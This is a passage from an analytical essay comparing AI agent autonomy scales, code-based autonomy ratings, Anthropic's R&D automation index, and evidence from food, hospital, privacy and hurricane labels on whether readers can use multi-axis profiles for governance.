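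He also worries much less about a Level 3 agent that makes small, reversible changes than about one that can move money, so he suggests setting controls by both level and type of action. The Cloud Security Alliance's risk assessment method already treats autonomy as one of four factors, alongside how critical the system is, what it may access and how far a failure could spread. He hopes defined levels would make the autonomy rating less subjective.

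### Four scales and two agents

Gartner, a research and advisory company, published a scale in May 2026. According to IT-Online, a technology news site, Gartner analyst Shiva Varma thinks companies fail with agents because they either restrict them all tightly or trust them all completely. Restricting a simple agent too much slows the work and pushes staff to build tools without the company's knowledge, while restricting an autonomous one too little exposes the company to errors and attacks. Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or withdraw autonomous agents because of gaps they find only after something has gone wrong. Gartner sells advice on this subject, and its forecast is not evidence that levels would prevent these failures.

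Gartner's recommended controls add up with each level of autonomy, much as Reavis's do. An agent that only reads needs limits on its data access and a usage log. One that gives advice also needs tests of its accuracy, and its users need training in how far to rely on it. Agents that act alone need continuous monitoring and a mechanism that halts them when they cross a threshold.

Researchers had already written their own scales. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) includes a scale of autonomy, though its main scale rates how capable and general an AI system is. The table lists the paper's autonomy levels beside those of the Cloud Security Alliance, Gartner, and Feng and colleagues.

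| Level | Cloud Security Alliance | Gartner | *Levels of AGI* (the AI's role) | Feng and colleagues (the user's role) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Informs only | None | No AI | None |
| 1 | Acts after approval of each action | Reads and reports | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Acts within an approved plan | Drafts and recommends | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Decides within set boundaries | Acts after approval of each action | Collaborator | Consultant |
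| 4 | Acts broadly while people monitor | Acts alone within guardrails | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Sets its own goals | None | Agent | Observer |

*Levels of AGI* uses "consultant" for the AI at Level 2, where it does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for the human at L3. A manager who has read one paper will misunderstand who is in charge when a colleague who has read the other says "we're at the consultant level."

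A hypothetical shop illustrates what happens to the scales' numbers. It uses two agents to manage its suppliers' accounts. When a clerk picks a record and asks for a correction, the first agent makes the change only after she approves it. The second works through the day's invoices by itself, updates the records and writes to suppliers, but must ask her before paying anyone.

| Scale | Asks before every change | Acts alone except for payments |
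|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Level 1 | Level 3 |
| Gartner | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| *Levels of AGI* | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 | L4 |

The cautious agent is at Level 3 on Gartner's scale, but on the Cloud Security Alliance's scale the freer agent is at Level 3. If the shop tells its insurer that the cautious agent is at Level 1, and the insurer uses Gartner's scale, the insurer will conclude that the agent can only read, when it can change the accounts. This happens even though each side has used its own scale correctly. Giving no number might be safer here, because the insurer would then have to ask what the agent does.

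All four scales put the second agent above the first, but the placements on the lower two rows depend on who chooses the records and plans the corrections, which the other two scales ignore. Suppose the cautious agent did both itself but still asked before each change. Its levels on the first two scales would stay the same, because a person would still approve every action. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the clerk would become an approver, so the agent would be at L4, the same level as the agent that asks only about payments. It would also fit Level 4 of *Levels of AGI*, because the AI would lead the work and the human would give feedback.

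The Cloud Security Alliance's scale translates only partly into Gartner's. The alliance's Level 0 covers Gartner's Levels 1 and 2, and its Level 1 matches Gartner's Level 3. Its Level 2, where one approval covers a whole plan, has no clear equivalent, because Gartner's Level 3 requires approval of every action and at Gartner's Level 4 people review only the exceptions. Translating either scale into that of Feng and colleagues requires knowing who makes the plans, which can't be determined from the level number alone.

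The confusion extends beyond these four. The appendix to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* compares scales for cars, medical robots and AI software. At Level 3, a medical robot carries out a plan that a person has selected. On a scale for human oversight, Level 3 means the AI acts unless a person vetoes the action. On a scale from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, it means the software chooses its next step from a list of actions people have set. On another, it means the AI can finish tasks, such as debugging, that take a person from under an hour to a few hours. This last scale measures capability and doesn't describe anyone's role.

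### What the driving levels had to work with

Agents lack the short list of standard parts that probably helped SAE's scale spread, and the companies that make them emphasize different things in their definitions. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to "independently accomplish tasks", and Anthropic's, which concerns a model's control over its own process and tools. The shop's cautious agent barely qualifies under OpenAI's definition.

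The level can also change with the job. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, express this as a function:

AutonomyLevel = f(Task, Context, CollaborationPattern)

The collaboration pattern is the set of rules a team uses to divide work and make decisions. The same agent might write code freely for a prototype but need a person's approval before it releases software in a regulated business. SAE handles a milder version of this problem by rating each feature of a car separately. This works because a car has only a few features, whereas an office agent gets a new task with every request.

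Hasan and colleagues build their own scale, AL0 to AL4, from four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start new tasks, and to change how the team works. An agent can have or lack each of these, which allows 16 combinations, and the scale covers four of them. AL0 and AL1 agents have none of the authorities, though an AL1 agent may make suggestions. AL2 agents may carry out tasks, AL3 agents may also divide tasks and start new ones, and AL4 agents have all four authorities. An agent that may divide up its assigned job but not start anything new has no level, although a cautious employer could easily want such an agent. The scale is a theoretical proposal, illustrated with a team of agents that write and rank software requirements.

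Agents also change quickly after people start using them. In August 2026 the newsletter *D.A.D. Week In Review* (The Daily AI Digest, 2026) reported that Anthropic would change the default setting of its programming assistant, Claude Code, on August 14. Until then Claude Code had asked permission before every action. Under the new default, which applies to three types of subscription, software reviews the actions and approves most of them. This moves the product from Level 3 to Level 4 on Gartner's scale. The product would also no longer fit Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's scale, which requires a human to approve each action.

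A company that recorded Claude Code's level in July would have had to check it again a few weeks later, though it had bought nothing new. Because the change was to a default, two people in the same office could also be using the product at different levels. Rating each mode separately would help, but someone would still have to notice which mode was on.

SAE, and later ISO, also backed the driving levels, but none of the four scales in the table comes from a formal standards body. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is an obvious candidate to choose or write a scale for agents. It published a framework of autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles in 2005. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, lists other work: supporting industry-written standards and American leadership in international standards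 bodies, encouraging open-source protocols for agents, and funding or conducting research on agents' security and identity.

A level scale could still come out of the work on industry standards, and NIST promised further guidelines. But the announcement focuses instead on NIST's worries that agents cannot connect reliably with outside systems and that people lack confidence in them. NIST invited comments on security and on how to identify and authorise an agent. It also planned to ask separate sectors what prevents them from adopting AI, and their answers may show whether hospitals and banks could share a scale.

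People can also come to share a scale by using it, without a formal standard. The AI Agent Index and ARC both use the scale of Feng and colleagues, so a reader can compare agents across the two publications directly. One scale might become the common one this way, as SAE's did. But SAE and BASt had drawn nearly the same distinctions, whereas Gartner orders agents by what they may do without approval, and Feng and colleagues order them by the user's role in the work. A committee that wanted to merge these scales would first have to decide what the levels should measure.

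### Reading a level from the code

If two organisations agreed on a scale, they would still need to agree where a given agent belongs on it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried to settle this by reading the agent's code instead of running the agent or asking its maker. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* they inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents that supplies the code for passing messages between a language model, its tools and its user.

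They rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two concern the agent's possible impact: what actions it can take, and how well its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether its interactions follow a fixed course, how often it consults a person, and what records people can see. For several of these, a rater can start from a setting in the code. An AutoGen agent, for example, has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". "Always" leads to a lower autonomy rating and "never" to a higher one.

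Three researchers rated the applications, and their overall agreement was 0.64 on a measure called Fleiss' kappa. This compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Here P is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and C is the share that would match by chance alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 40% of pairs would match by chance, a kappa of 0.64 means that about 78% matched.

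The raters agreed fairly well on how often an agent consults a person (0.65) and on how it organises its interactions (0.67). They agreed much less on what actions it can take (0.30), partly because developers can add their own tools, which don't appear in AutoGen's settings. This makes the ratings harder to use for judging possible harm. Ten applications are also too few to show how the method would perform across the whole market.

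Cihon, Stein and colleagues did not combine the five ratings into one overall level, and two of the systems they rated suggest why. GPT-Academic always consults its user, but it can run any code, with access to the internet and the computer it is on. AutoTx never consults its user, but it has only preset tools and runs inside a container, a sealed-off part of the machine. These real systems resemble the toolbox and calculator agents that Feng and colleagues imagined. A scale based on how often an agent consults its user would rank AutoTx well above GPT-Academic, and one based on what it can access would reverse that order.

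Even the setting for human input is not a fully reliable guide to an agent's autonomy. An agent set to "always" ask for input may still continue without a person after a delay if its developer has given it an automatic reply. A person may also be chatting with one agent while it directs several others that never consult anyone, so an inspector who finds a human in the loop may be falsely reassured. The researchers ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They think the answer may depend on which kinds of action need approval.

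Their method partly answers Reavis's question about audits. An inspector with access to the code can check whether an approval gate exists before the agent has a chance to do harm. But the code doesn't show how the agent behaves in practice or whether its user reads the approval requests, and a company may not let the inspector see it. Some of the applications were also platforms for building agents, so their autonomy depends on what each user builds.

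Most of the developers had kept most of AutoGen's default settings for oversight. The exception was Composio, an application that consistently ran code outside the protective container. Levels could therefore be easier to apply if a framework's makers built a defined level into its defaults, since many products might end up at that level without their developers reading a standard.

### Counting work at a level

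Levels can also help track a single organisation over time. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures meant to show the public how far AI is taking over the work of building its successors. One of them, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, gives the share of the company's AI research and development that its Claude models carry out at each level of automation.

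Anthropic's levels come from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published three months earlier by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. O\*NET is a database that economists use to divide American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI's researchers found O\*NET's entries far too broad for AI research, so they listed more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run and catching problems, and rated each from 0 to 5. Anthropic labels the same levels AL0 to AL5.

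| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Everything |
| AL1 | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or polishing text | Work as they did before |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Do most of the work and review everything |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
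| AL5 ("autonomous") | Completes the task | Little or nothing |

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none at AL5. To reach AL5, an AI system would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement.

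Comparing these figures with another scale requires care because the same label can mean different things. At AL3 on Epoch AI's scale, the AI works under close human direction, while at AL3 on the scale of Hasan and colleagues, also from 2026, it may start parts of the work itself.

The index reports the share of work at AL4 or above rather than an average level, which is appropriate for an ordinal scale. Fixed definitions also let Anthropic be more exact than saying Claude does a lot more than it used to. Other AI companies could publish the same figure, and Anthropic hopes they will.

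But the share of work above a threshold depends on where raters draw the line. AL3 covers "large parts" of a task and AL4 covers "most" of it, and two careful people could disagree about which applies. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". If more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above and 26% is at AL4, then at least 64% is at AL3. If slightly more generous raters moved a quarter of that AL3 work up a level, the index would rise from 26% to 42% with no change in what Claude does.

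In this case the raters were also Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, of which 378 were the most detailed. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

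A model might overrate work by models like itself, or take a confident Slack message as proof that a task went well. If Anthropic replaces the rater with a newer Claude, part of any later change in the percentage could come from the new rater. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to come from the rating alone, especially since Anthropic's staff would notice if the figure didn't match their daily work. But the exact percentage deserves little weight until people outside the company have rated a sample of the same tasks.

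The index also doesn't show how much faster the research goes. Suppose the 26% of the work used to take 26% of the time, and Claude now does it instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The gain could be close to nothing if the slowest steps still depend on people, or larger if AI also speeds up the tasks it doesn't lead. Epoch AI also notes that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before progress accelerates sharply, and that some tasks humans need, such as writing a memo for colleagues, may disappear.

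Outsiders have begun to study the question of speed directly. Anthropic let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, see internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

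## Can ordinary readers use a label with several ratings?

METR's staff could study Anthropic's internal evidence before judging how fast the company's research was going, but someone deciding whether to give an agent access to her email has only a few minutes and the product page. Defenders of a single level can reasonably doubt that she would read a profile with separate ratings for autonomy, tools and possible harm.

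Researchers could test that doubt by showing one group an agent's level and another group its profile, then asking both groups what the agent might do without permission. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, so the evidence must come from studies of slightly different questions about AI, and from studies of labels for food, hospitals, privacy policies and storms.

### The nearest tests with AI

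*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with three versions of an agent that writes messages for its user. One needed approval for every message, one sent everything by itself, and one asked only when it detected sensitive information. Participants learned how autonomous their agent was by using it, not from a label, so the experiment cannot show whether a label would have prepared them.

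In the fourth experiment of *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), 1,451 Americans received information about an AI that was or wasn't autonomous and was or wasn't sentient. The researchers dropped the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", which they had used in the three earlier experiments, because the labels alone might have called up ideas that people already held. A published autonomy level could also call up such ideas.

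*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes closer to testing labels. Its 2,610 participants each discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three warnings: that they were talking to an AI, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and could affect them in ways the warning described. The first warning made no detectable difference to what people thought of the chatbot. The strongest warning lowered their opinion of its answers, but only by 0.14 standard deviations, and they felt just as understood and cared for. None of the warnings made people much less susceptible to its advice.

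Designers have also shown people draft labels for AI models. One interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) called them "informative at a glance", while another expected complications "which I don't think you can necessarily cover in a label". Opinions like these are a reason to test whether readers can use the labels, but they don't show whether readers can.

### Ranking pizzas

Food labels have been tested in much larger trials. *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) compared five of them in an online survey of 12,015 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of the five labels, assigned at random.

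| Label | What it shows | Rise in correct rankings: pizzas | Cakes | Cereals | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | One overall grade, coloured from green to red | 47% | 229% | 95% | 3.07 |
| Multiple Traffic Lights | Five separate items, coloured green, amber or red | 30% | 143% | 50% | 1.77 |
| Health Star Rating | One overall grade in stars | 19% | 87% | 46% | 1.37 |
| Warning symbol | An alert when a nutrient exceeds a healthy amount | 13% | 92% | 40% | 1.28 |
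| Reference Intakes | Grams and percentages | 12% | 17% | 27% | 1 (baseline) |

The odds ratios compare how much people improved with each label and with Reference Intakes. For example, if 20% of people had improved with Reference Intakes, the ratios would imply that about 43% improved with Nutri-Score, 31% with the traffic lights and 26% with the stars.

Nutri-Score came first in every country, though in Mexico it barely beat the traffic lights. Both labels use the same colours, so Nutri-Score's lead suggests that one grade is easier to use than several ratings. But the traffic lights beat the Health Stars, which also give one overall grade, in ten of the 12 countries. Egnell and colleagues think colour matters because it catches the eye. Only 57% of people recalled seeing the stars, compared with 72% for the traffic lights. Poor design can therefore cancel the advantage of giving one rating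 instead of five.

The task also suited a summary grade. Participants had to rank products by overall nutritional quality, which Nutri-Score shows directly, while people with the traffic lights had to work it out from five items. Participants didn't have to choose by a single nutrient, as a shopper with high blood pressure might if she only wants to know which pizza has the least salt. Two pizzas with the same Nutri-Score can differ in salt, and the traffic lights would show her the difference.

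People did not perform best with the label they liked most. *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Talati, Egnell and colleagues, 2019) reports that people in the same survey rated the traffic lights most favourably. A company that chose its label by asking customers which they liked might not choose the one that best helped them rank products.

The evidence for Nutri-Score is in dispute, partly because of who produced it. Two members of Egnell's team, Hercberg and Julia, had written a paper on developing the label a year earlier. *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System along the Reasoning for Scientific Substantiation* counted 18 studies of the label's effects on consumers and found that 12 came from the developers' research group or its affiliates. The review also gave little weight to studies that had people rank three products online, since shoppers do not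 buy food that way. *Corrigendum* (2024), a correction in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, cites a review that found mostly positive results from the developers and mostly negative ones from independent researchers. It adds that the reviewers may also have had a conflict of interest because of industry funding.

The narrow result is still believable, because people should rank products better when the label has already ranked them. The dispute matters more for what people buy. A later review, *Beyond Nutrient Profiling*, also finds that Nutri-Score often helps people rank products better than other labels do, but it finds only modest improvements in purchases.

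### Choosing a hospital

Patients comparing hospitals may have to weigh death rates, waiting times, costs and other patients' opinions. *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments, with 303 adults of working age, on how to present such figures. In the first, people who received less information understood the important facts about cost and quality better, and more of them chose a higher-quality hospital. In the second, people made better choices when the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate. In the third, people did better when higher numbers always meant better performance.

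The benefits were largest for people with low numeracy, who have trouble understanding and using numbers. Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins (2014), in *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act*, cite a national survey that put 22% of American adults at the lowest of four levels of numeracy and another 33% at the next. They also describe a study of health insurance in which less numerate people could usually find the plan with the lowest monthly premium, but only about a third could tell which plan was better for someone who needed a lot of care, a question that requires combining several numbers.

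Good design can make this kind of comparison much easier. *Best Practices in Public Reporting No. 1*, a guide Hibbard and Sofaer wrote for a US health agency, describes an experiment in which people had to pick out the three best and three worst performers. Of those who saw a plain report, 16% succeeded, compared with 89% of those who saw a report that listed performers in order, used symbols instead of numbers, added an overall score and cut the categories from nine to five. The experiment supports summaries, but the better report still gave people five separate ratings. We also can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the overall score, because putting the best performers at the top of the page nearly answers the question by itself.

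Reducing the amount of information doesn't always help. Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, showed 414 Dutch people 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about each of three hospitals. The number of facts slightly affected how well people understood the information, but not which hospital they chose or how easy they found the choice. Age and literacy mattered more. But one hospital was at least as good as the others on every measure, so nobody had to decide whether, say, better pain control was worth a less experienced surgeon, and almost all the participants scored highly on the literacy test. The result suggests that highly literate readers can cope with more information when the choice is easy. It doesn't contradict what Peters and colleagues found about people who struggle with numbers.

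Readers may also need different information to avoid a bad option than to find a good one. *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients' decision making* reports a survey in Yunnan, China, that showed patients doctors' performance as either stars or numbers. The two groups did equally well at identifying the best doctors, but the odds of correctly identifying a poor performer were about 2.6 times as high with numbers as with stars.

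### Finding one fact in a privacy policy

Readers of a privacy policy often want a single fact, such as whether a company will pass on their phone number. Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010), in *Standardizing privacy notices*, tested a standardised table modelled on food nutrition labels. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018), which proposes a similar label for data, reports that in such tests people found information faster and more accurately with the privacy label than with the alternatives, and enjoyed reading it more.

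Shortening a privacy policy had not been enough to make it clear. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) gave each of 749 internet users one of three formats: an ordinary policy, a short summary attached to the full policy, or a brief list of bullet points in standard wording. People could not reliably understand the companies' practices with any of them. The table may have done better because it put each kind of information in a fixed place, so readers who had learned the layout from one company's table could find the same fact in another's.

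### Which part of the storm is dangerous

The American hurricane category, from 1 to 5, rates only wind speed. Yet wind causes about 8% of hurricane deaths in the United States, compared with 49% for storm surge and 27% for rain. Storm surge is sea water that a storm pushes ashore. Hurricane Katrina was a Category 3 storm in 2005, but its floods made it one of the country's worst disasters.

These figures come from Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues (2025), *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system*. The new system rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, then gives an overall category no lower than the highest of the three. The category can be one step higher than that when two serious hazards coincide, up to a maximum of 6.

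Mol and colleagues recruited 4,000 people in coastal states, and each read warnings about ten invented storms. Every warning gave the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Half the participants also saw the usual wind category, while the other half saw the new overall category and a category for each hazard.

People with the separate ratings correctly identified the main hazard in an average of 3.7 of the ten storms, compared with 1.3 for the others. Wind was the main hazard in only two storms, so a person who answered "wind" every time would have scored 2. The gain probably came from the separate ratings, because an overall category cannot show which hazard produced it.

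An average of 3.7 is still poor, partly because the marking was strict. Some storms had two hazards of equal rank, and the researchers accepted only one answer. More flexible marking doubled the average across both groups, and the new system stayed ahead. Scores also varied widely among people who saw the separate ratings, with many getting all ten storms right and many others getting none or one. Those who clicked for more information did slightly worse, presumably because they were already confused.

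The new system had smaller effects on what people planned to do. In the four storms where the new category was at least two steps higher than the old one, intention to evacuate averaged 4.3 out of 5 with the new system and 4.1 with the old. In two storms where the categories were the same, the new system lowered the average from 3.1 to 2.7. Mol and colleagues suggest that a surge of 8 feet sounds less frightening when it is labelled Category 2. The label could save people an unnecessary journey or persuade somebody to stay who ought to leave. The difference in plans to use sandbags was too small to show whether the new system helped.

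As with Nutri-Score, the people testing the system had an interest in it. Axios' *Why a USF researcher says hurricane categories need an overhaul* (2025) reports that Jennifer Collins, who co-wrote the study, developed the scale in 2021 with researchers from the Netherlands. In its favour, the team registered its predictions in advance and published the evacuation result that contradicted them.

### Ranking and warning

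These studies seem to conflict largely because they gave people different tasks. Shoppers ranking pizzas and patients looking for the best hospital were comparing options on a goal agreed in advance, so a summary or a shorter list helped because it left them less to compare. Residents facing a storm had to learn which danger applied, and readers of a privacy policy wanted a particular fact. Separate ratings or entries helped them because combining these would have hidden the answer.

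Two storms from the hurricane experiment both had Category 3 winds, but one brought Category 5 rain and a Category 1 surge, while the other brought Category 2 rain and a Category 5 surge. The old system rated both storms Category 3, and the new one rated both Category 5. The new rating is better because it reflects how dangerous the storms are, but a family on the seafront still can't tell from it which storm will flood their house with seawater.

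Nutri-Score ranks food on a goal most people share, since most would take the healthier of two cereals if taste and price were the same. Choosing between agents is also a ranking task of a sort, but autonomy levels do not rank agents on an agreed goal. The same person might want an L2 agent for her tax return and an L4 agent for sorting her holiday photographs. Trials with shoppers would be better evidence for a grade of how reliably agents complete a job, because such a grade would be more like Nutri-Score.

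A user who has chosen an agent and is about to connect it to her accounts needs a warning. Suppose two agents are both at L4 on the scale of Feng and colleagues, where the user approves consequential actions. The first asks before it spends money but writes to her clients without asking. The second shows her every email but deletes old files without asking. The first might alarm a lawyer, and the second a photographer. Both can learn from the level that they would have more control than with an L5 agent, which would offer only an off-switch, but they can't learn from it what to watch for.

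How much this matters depends on what goes wrong for users in practice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 people who knew ChatGPT but had little experience of handing tasks to agents. It examines whether dissatisfied users are reacting to mistakes in an agent's work or to the agent doing more than they thought they had authorised. Buyers need a good ranking of quality if the main complaint is poor work, but if it is overstepping, they need to know beforehand what the agent can do without them, and the hurricane experiment becomes the closer comparison.

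Even that comparison has limits, because people already know what wind and rain are, while "agency" and "generality" mean little to most of them. Hibbard and Sofaer warn that readers ignore measures they don't understand and sometimes take them to mean the opposite. Some patients, for example, see long hospital stays as a good sign because they think the hospital lets people stay as long as they need. A buyer could easily take "Autonomy: high" as praise, but would be less likely to misread "Sends emails without asking: yes".

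The successful labels were also short. The hurricane warnings had three hazard ratings, the traffic-light labels had five items, and the better hospital report had five categories. These trials give some support to a profile that rates a handful of familiar dangers, but none to one with a dozen technical axes. Moving the other ratings to a linked page may not help the people who most need them, if they behave like the confused readers who clicked for more information about the storms.

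Unlike someone reading a storm warning, an agent's user has usually decided that she wants the agent, and the label stands between her and using it. People in the chatbot experiment who read that the system was sycophantic thought a little less of it but remained about as open to its advice. Likewise, a user might fully understand that an agent sends emails without asking and still click "Accept".

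## Can regulators and companies govern by a profile?

A user who clicks "Accept" decides in a few seconds. A regulator or a company's security team can spend days on the decision and hire people who know the terms, so a profile that the user would skip might still suit them. Their difficulty is that someone has to find the ratings for every agent and write rules for all the possible combinations.

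### Four axes

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes rating every agent from 0 to 5 on four axes. The EU AI Act already sorts AI systems by overall risk, but two systems can be equally risky for different reasons and need different safeguards. The paper therefore links each axis to its own decision.

| Axis | Grade 1 | Grade 5 | What the grade helps to decide |
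|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: acting without outside control | One automated task, with direct oversight of everything else | All tasks, with no oversight | How closely to monitor the agent |
| Efficacy: power to change surroundings that matter to people | A few limited actions in a simulation | Near-total control of a physical environment | How strict the safety requirements should be |
| Goal complexity | One goal, pursued directly | Sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | How to check that the agent does what people want |
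| Generality: range of tasks | One task, such as a single game | Every kind of human mental work | Whether to write rules for one sector or for many |

Grade 0 means the system lacks the property. In their view, something that pursues no goal or cannot affect its surroundings is not an agent.

They rated four systems as examples. All four are dated now, but the ratings still show what a profile adds.

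| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, although AlphaGo can affect only a simulated board and Claude could control a browser and call other software. An official who saw only the autonomy grade would have no reason to treat them differently. Officials also need different parts of the profile depending on what they regulate. A road-safety agency would care most about the Waymo car's autonomy and efficacy. A labour ministry might worry more about Claude, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect more general agents to displace a wider range of workers.

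The autonomy axis is adapted from the driving levels. At grade 2 a person must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time, like the driver of a Level 2 car. At grade 4 the system works alone in certain circumstances, as a robotaxi does. But the axis also partly measures how many things an agent can do, which the generality axis is supposed to measure, because grade 1 covers a single automated task and grade 2 a range of them. The calculator agent could be at grade 1 because it does a single task, or at grade 5 because nobody oversees it.

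Efficacy has a problem of its own, because it combines two ratings. One is the agent's impact within its environment, which can be constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The other is the type of environment, which can be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical. If each is numbered from 1 to 3 in that order, the published grades follow a simple formula:

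efficacy = impact + environment − 1

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents by adding ordinal ratings. An agent that can only observe gets 0, while grade 3 covers a robot that can make a few small movements, an adviser with substantial influence over what people do, and a program with complete control of a simulation. Adding ordinal ratings, like averaging them, assumes that the steps between them are similar in size. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say the weightings may need adjusting and that the grades are only a first guide.

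Their example of why efficacy matters is also hard to grade. They contrast an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. The second fits none of the three environments, because it needs no person to pass on its orders and touches no physical object. Raters may struggle here in practice too, as raters in the AutoGen study did when judging what actions an agent could take.

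### 1,296 combinations and a short rule

Four axes with six grades each allow 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 profiles. Excluding those with a 0 on any axis still leaves 625. No legislature could write 625 sets of duties, and no company could train its staff to apply them.

A rule can give each axis its own safeguard, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest, instead of setting a separate duty for each profile. It then needs at most 24 entries, one for each grade on each axis, and fewer if neighbouring grades share an entry.

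A rule can also combine thresholds. Suppose a company requires a director's signature for any agent at grade 4 or above on both autonomy and efficacy, waives review for any agent at grade 2 or below on both, and sends all others to an ordinary review. The first group contains 144 of the 1,296 profiles, the second 324 and the third 828, but staff only need to look up an agent's two grades to know which treatment applies.

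Under this rule, the Waymo car needs a signature, ChatGPT-3.5 needs no review, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and AlphaGo each get an ordinary review. Reviewing AlphaGo is unnecessary, since a program that can only place stones on a simulated board poses little danger to the company. The drafter could fix this by also waiving review for anything at efficacy grade 1 or below. This would add a clause to the rule, but two people with the same ratings would still reach the same answer.

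The AI Agent Index chose its products with a rule of this kind, which set minimums for four properties similar to these axes. Staufer and colleagues narrowed 95 candidates to 30 and defined the vaguer properties in terms a person can check. For goal complexity, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. For power over its environment, it had to be able to choose its tools and to change things on a computer as well as read them.

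The sorting also used criteria other than the four properties, such as the developer's market value. Decisions on some ambiguous cases waited until the products had been studied in full. Clear thresholds on several axes reduced the room for argument but didn't remove it.

### Filling in thirty profiles

The Index is also the best available measure of how much work a detailed profile takes. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 entries. Seven of them each annotated the fields they knew best across all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They had to settle discrepancies by discussion in 37 entries, under 3% of the total. The entries they could fill average 14 words, so a typical agent's record is a little over 500 words, or about a page.

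That is a manageable amount for seven people to write and for an official to read. The bigger problem was missing information. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources and their correspondence with developers, and they found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. Business agents had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%, followed by browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%.

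The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the records. By publication, 23% of them had responded in some form, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

Cutting the form from 45 fields to one would not have filled these gaps, because nobody outside a company can take its safety tests into account if it doesn't publish them. Unlike a research team, a regulator can demand answers, as NHTSA does from carmakers by threatening daily fines.

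Even a regulator would have trouble with facts that no single company holds. HubSpot, for example, sells Breeze, a platform on which other businesses build agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use those agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model, so an official who wanted the whole profile would have to ask both. Other facts would be easier to collect. Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an official could examine each model once and use the result for many products.

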